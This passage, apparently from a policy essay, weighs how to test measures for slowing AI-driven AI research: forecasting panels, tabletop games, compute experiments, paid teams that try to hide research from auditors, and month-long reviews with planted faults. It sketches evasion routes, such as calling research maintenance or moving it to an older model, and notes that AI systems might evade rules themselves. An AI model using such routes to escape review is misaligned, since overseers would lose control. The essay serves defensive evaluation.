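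METR calls its results only suggestive. The sample was small, and participants' answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude, so replacing a few participants could have changed the medians substantially. Participants also forecast what would follow from certain test results, not from an intervention. The survey could easily be adapted by having forecasters estimate the chance of a tripling with and without a legally required review between generations. The difference would be their estimate of the review's effect.

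A government is more likely to require reviews if AI is already accelerating, so a forecaster who hears that the law has passed might raise their estimate of the chance of a tripling. The reviews would then appear to speed AI up. To avoid this, the question's writer could tell forecasters to assume that a coin toss decides whether the law takes effect, with everything else the same.

It would be better to put such questions to a larger, continuing panel than to run another one-off pilot. The Forecasting Research Institute already runs such a panel, and its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a round of questions on how AI will affect AI research. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest its median expert has been substantially underestimating progress. Forecasts of an intervention's effects could contain the same error, and nobody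 could check them until the intervention was in force.

### Tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, people play companies, governments or AI systems and make decisions as a scenario unfolds. This can expose problems that a forecaster working alone might miss. The exercise with the longest published record is Intelligence Rising, which simulates an AI race between the United States, China and several companies. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 games over four years. Players repeatedly made international agreements and put them under strain, and cybersecurity often decided the outcome.

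These findings are relevant to any plan that depends on an agreement, but they are the facilitators' impressions of games they designed and ran themselves. The games also varied in many ways at once, so comparing them can't show how much any one rule changed the outcome.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a narrower exercise that RAND, a US research organisation, ran four times. Players acted as the US president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI system, and many doubted that the United States could respond effectively. The exercise didn't test a slowdown, but its result counts against deterrence by sabotage, which requires a government to identify the culprit within weeks and then act.

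The AI Futures Project also runs an exercise, and about 25 tabletop exercises informed its scenario *AI 2027*. Adler, in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, describes playing the AI system. Each half-hour round stood for a few months, and dice helped decide what happened. Adler admits that a person can't come up with a superintelligence's plans. Another danger is that designers who expect a fast takeoff will write rules that produce one, and the results can't then count as evidence for it.

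Games are better suited to testing compliance. Organisers could run the same scenario 40 times, tossing a coin before each game to decide whether a month-long review is compulsory. They would record when players first shortened or skipped a review, and how close the nearest rival was. With 20 games in each group, the trial could detect only large effects, because a difference of less than about 30 percentage points could easily be chance. I would still pay most attention to the reasons players gave for cheating, since a real company might have the same reasons.

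### Experiments

Epoch AI's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that researchers have already learned most of what they can from theory and historical data. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments on the points that matter most. One would separate the gains that come from better data from those that come from better algorithms. Another would test how well algorithms that work in small training runs carry over to large ones. A third would randomly assign researchers different compute budgets and measure how much they achieve.

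The third experiment would also test two interventions directly. Every team would get the same task, such as reducing the compute needed to train a small model to a fixed score. Each team would be randomly assigned either all or half of the usual compute for experiments and, separately, either all or half of the usual number of AI copies. If labour can replace experiments, halving the experimental compute will hardly matter. If experiments count for two thirds of research effort, halving the experimental compute will make teams take 1.59 times as long, while halving the number of copies will make them take 1.26 times as long.

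If equally equipped teams typically differed by a factor of about 1.6, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting the effect of less experimental compute would need around 40 teams. Detecting the smaller effect of fewer copies would take around 150. No company is likely to spare 150 teams of human researchers, but the teams could consist of AI agents. The agents that Chen and colleagues used for safety research cost about $4 an hour. Agents would also be more relevant, because the interventions are meant to slow research by AI.

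A company could test review delays in a similar way by giving a new model to half of its research teams immediately and to the other half a month later. METR has already run a randomised trial of AI tools with experienced open-source programmers, which 3Blue1Brown's *METR* describes. But this design would miss the feedback loop, because the two groups share discoveries and contribute to the same next model. The trial would show how much one delay slows a team, but not how the slowdown builds up over several generations of models.

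To test the loop itself, the company would have to run two loops, giving two isolated groups of AI agents identical copies of a small model. Each group could improve its own copy for five or six rounds, with compulsory waits for only one group. I think this is the most informative experiment anyone could do at a reasonable price, because it would measure the compounding that anyone modelling an intelligence explosion has to assume.

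Even a well-designed small trial may not show how an intervention would work at large scale. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, AI researchers said that some new algorithms work at large scale but not at small scale, and they were unsure how far many small experiments could replace a large one. A compute limit might therefore look harmless in a trial with small models but be severe for a leading company, or the other way round. Ho and Whitfill accept that testing ideas at the largest scale takes as much compute as training a leading model, which few organisations can afford. They don't expect experiments to settle the debate. One reader of their article doubted that experiments would add much to existing machine-learning research, and would rather study what stops AI from doing particular research tasks.

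### Paying people to cheat

Experiments like these only show what happens when everyone follows the rule, so a regulator could also hire a team to try to break it. The team should include people who have run research at an AI company, and it should have the same resources as a company, including AI systems, accountants and lawyers. The regulator would pay the team more for each extra bit of capability research it got past the auditors. OpenAI tested its own security in a similar way in September 2026, using teams of AI agents.

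The auditors shouldn't know when an attempt to cheat is under way. They should also inspect sites where everyone is behaving honestly, so that the test measures false accusations. Without those sites, an auditor could get a perfect score by accusing every company.

A successful attempt at evasion proves that the rule has a hole, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it has none. If the auditors catch all 20 attempts, the true rate of successful evasion could still be as high as 14% (at the usual 95% confidence level). If they catch all 60 of 60, it could still be as high as 5%. These figures also assume that future cheats will be no better than the hired team, which is doubtful if the cheats have help from AI systems far better than today's.

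The results are more useful when evaluators convert them into months of delay. Suppose a rule halves a company's research chips, but the hired team hides research on another 20% of the original chips. The company then has 70% of its chips, and the passage takes 9.6 months instead of the 13 it would take with full compliance. The rule adds about three months, less than half the intended delay.

### What the pauses of 2026 can show

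OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026, but the pauses were far too short to study as natural experiments using public measures of capability. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 15 points a year, so if all progress stopped for two weeks, the score would end up about 0.6 points lower than otherwise. Epoch's own revisions sometimes change a model's score by as much as one point, which would hide an effect of that size.

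OpenAI's 11-day stop in September would have subtracted less than half a point. Anthropic's six-week delay could subtract 1.7 points, but only if all of its research stopped, and most of it is continuing. The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay will set back dangerous capabilities by two or three days, which would subtract about a tenth of a point.

The effect of a pause is also hard to measure for other reasons. The top score belongs to whichever company is ahead, so one company's pause may leave it unchanged. Models come out every month or two, and a pause might not change a release date. OpenAI also resumed work with new monitoring that uses more computing power, so any later slowdown might be due to the monitoring rather than the pause. If ideas piled up during the pause, progress afterwards would be faster than usual and would hide some of the loss.

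A flat or rising index after a pause is therefore no evidence either way about whether pauses work. Longer-lasting measures would be easier to detect. If a rule permanently halved progress to 7.5 points a year, the score would be two points below the forecast after about three months, which is more than the revisions could explain.

The companies' internal records could show more. OpenAI knows how many experiments it ran before, during and after each pause, and how much compute it needed to reach a fixed test score. Comparing the teams that had to stop with the teams that didn't would give a rough estimate of how much progress the company lost in each pause and how quickly it caught up.

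### What no test can reproduce

No test can reproduce an intelligence explosion without starting one. A realistic test would need AI systems that can do all of AI research, running at full scale and building their own successors.

Evaluators can therefore only test the parts of an intervention separately: whether less compute slows research, whether auditors notice cheating, and whether people keep to a rule when a rival is close. They then have to combine the results in a model, and nobody can check whether the model combines them correctly. Some conditions will also be new. Most importantly, AI systems might help a company evade the rule or evade it on their own. For these reasons, an intervention that depends on few untested steps is preferable, even to one that looks better in the table. An intervention that can start while people still do much of the research is also preferable, because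 evaluators can then see how it works and correct it before progress becomes too fast.

### An example: month-long reviews

One proposal would require a company to stop capability research for a month after each generation while people review the new system. The evaluation starts with what would happen without the reviews. In the reference case, with three-month generations, going from 10 to 1,000 takes about 12 months without reviews and should take 16 with them. If the approved AI systems spend each review on safety research, they will do as much work in those four extra months as the original workforce would do in about 22 years. The company would register these predictions and its training schedule before the first review.

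The table above shows that reviews add between 1 and 12 months under every assumption, depending mostly on how many generations fit into the window. So the model supports reviews as a way to guarantee some time at each step, but gives much less support to any particular estimate of how many months they add.

Forecasters and players would then address whether companies would really stop. If most players shorten the reviews once a rival is within three months of them, a voluntary rule would do little, and the evaluation should continue only for a legal rule.

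Anthropic's new 14-day wait offers a small natural experiment, because it applies to capability researchers but not to safety and security teams. The two groups do different work, so evaluators could measure how much each group's output in those two weeks differs from its own output before the rule, and then compare the changes. The experiment with two isolated loops would then show whether the losses add up over several generations or the agents catch up after each wait.

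Evaluators also need to test the quality of the reviews. They could plant faults in some of the models, such as a tendency to hide mistakes, and count how many the reviewers find in a month. If the reviewers miss most of them, the month of review still delays research but does little to make the next generation safe.

Finally, a hired team would try to keep capability research going during a review, perhaps by calling it maintenance or moving it to an older model. This is the most important test, because if the previous generation of models continues its research, the reviews add only about three weeks in total instead of four months.

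Auditors can check fairly directly whether research stopped during a review. They save a copy of the company's training code and data when the review begins. When it ends, they train the same model with the old version and with the new one, and compare how much compute each needs to reach a fixed score. They should use the largest model they can afford, since some improvements don't show up in small ones. If research stopped, the two versions will need about the same amount of compute. At the starting pace of the reference case, an ordinary month of research raises efficiency by 13%. If efficiency rises at that rate during reviews too, the reviews have delayed the use of each new model without slowing research, and so have failed as a way to gain time.
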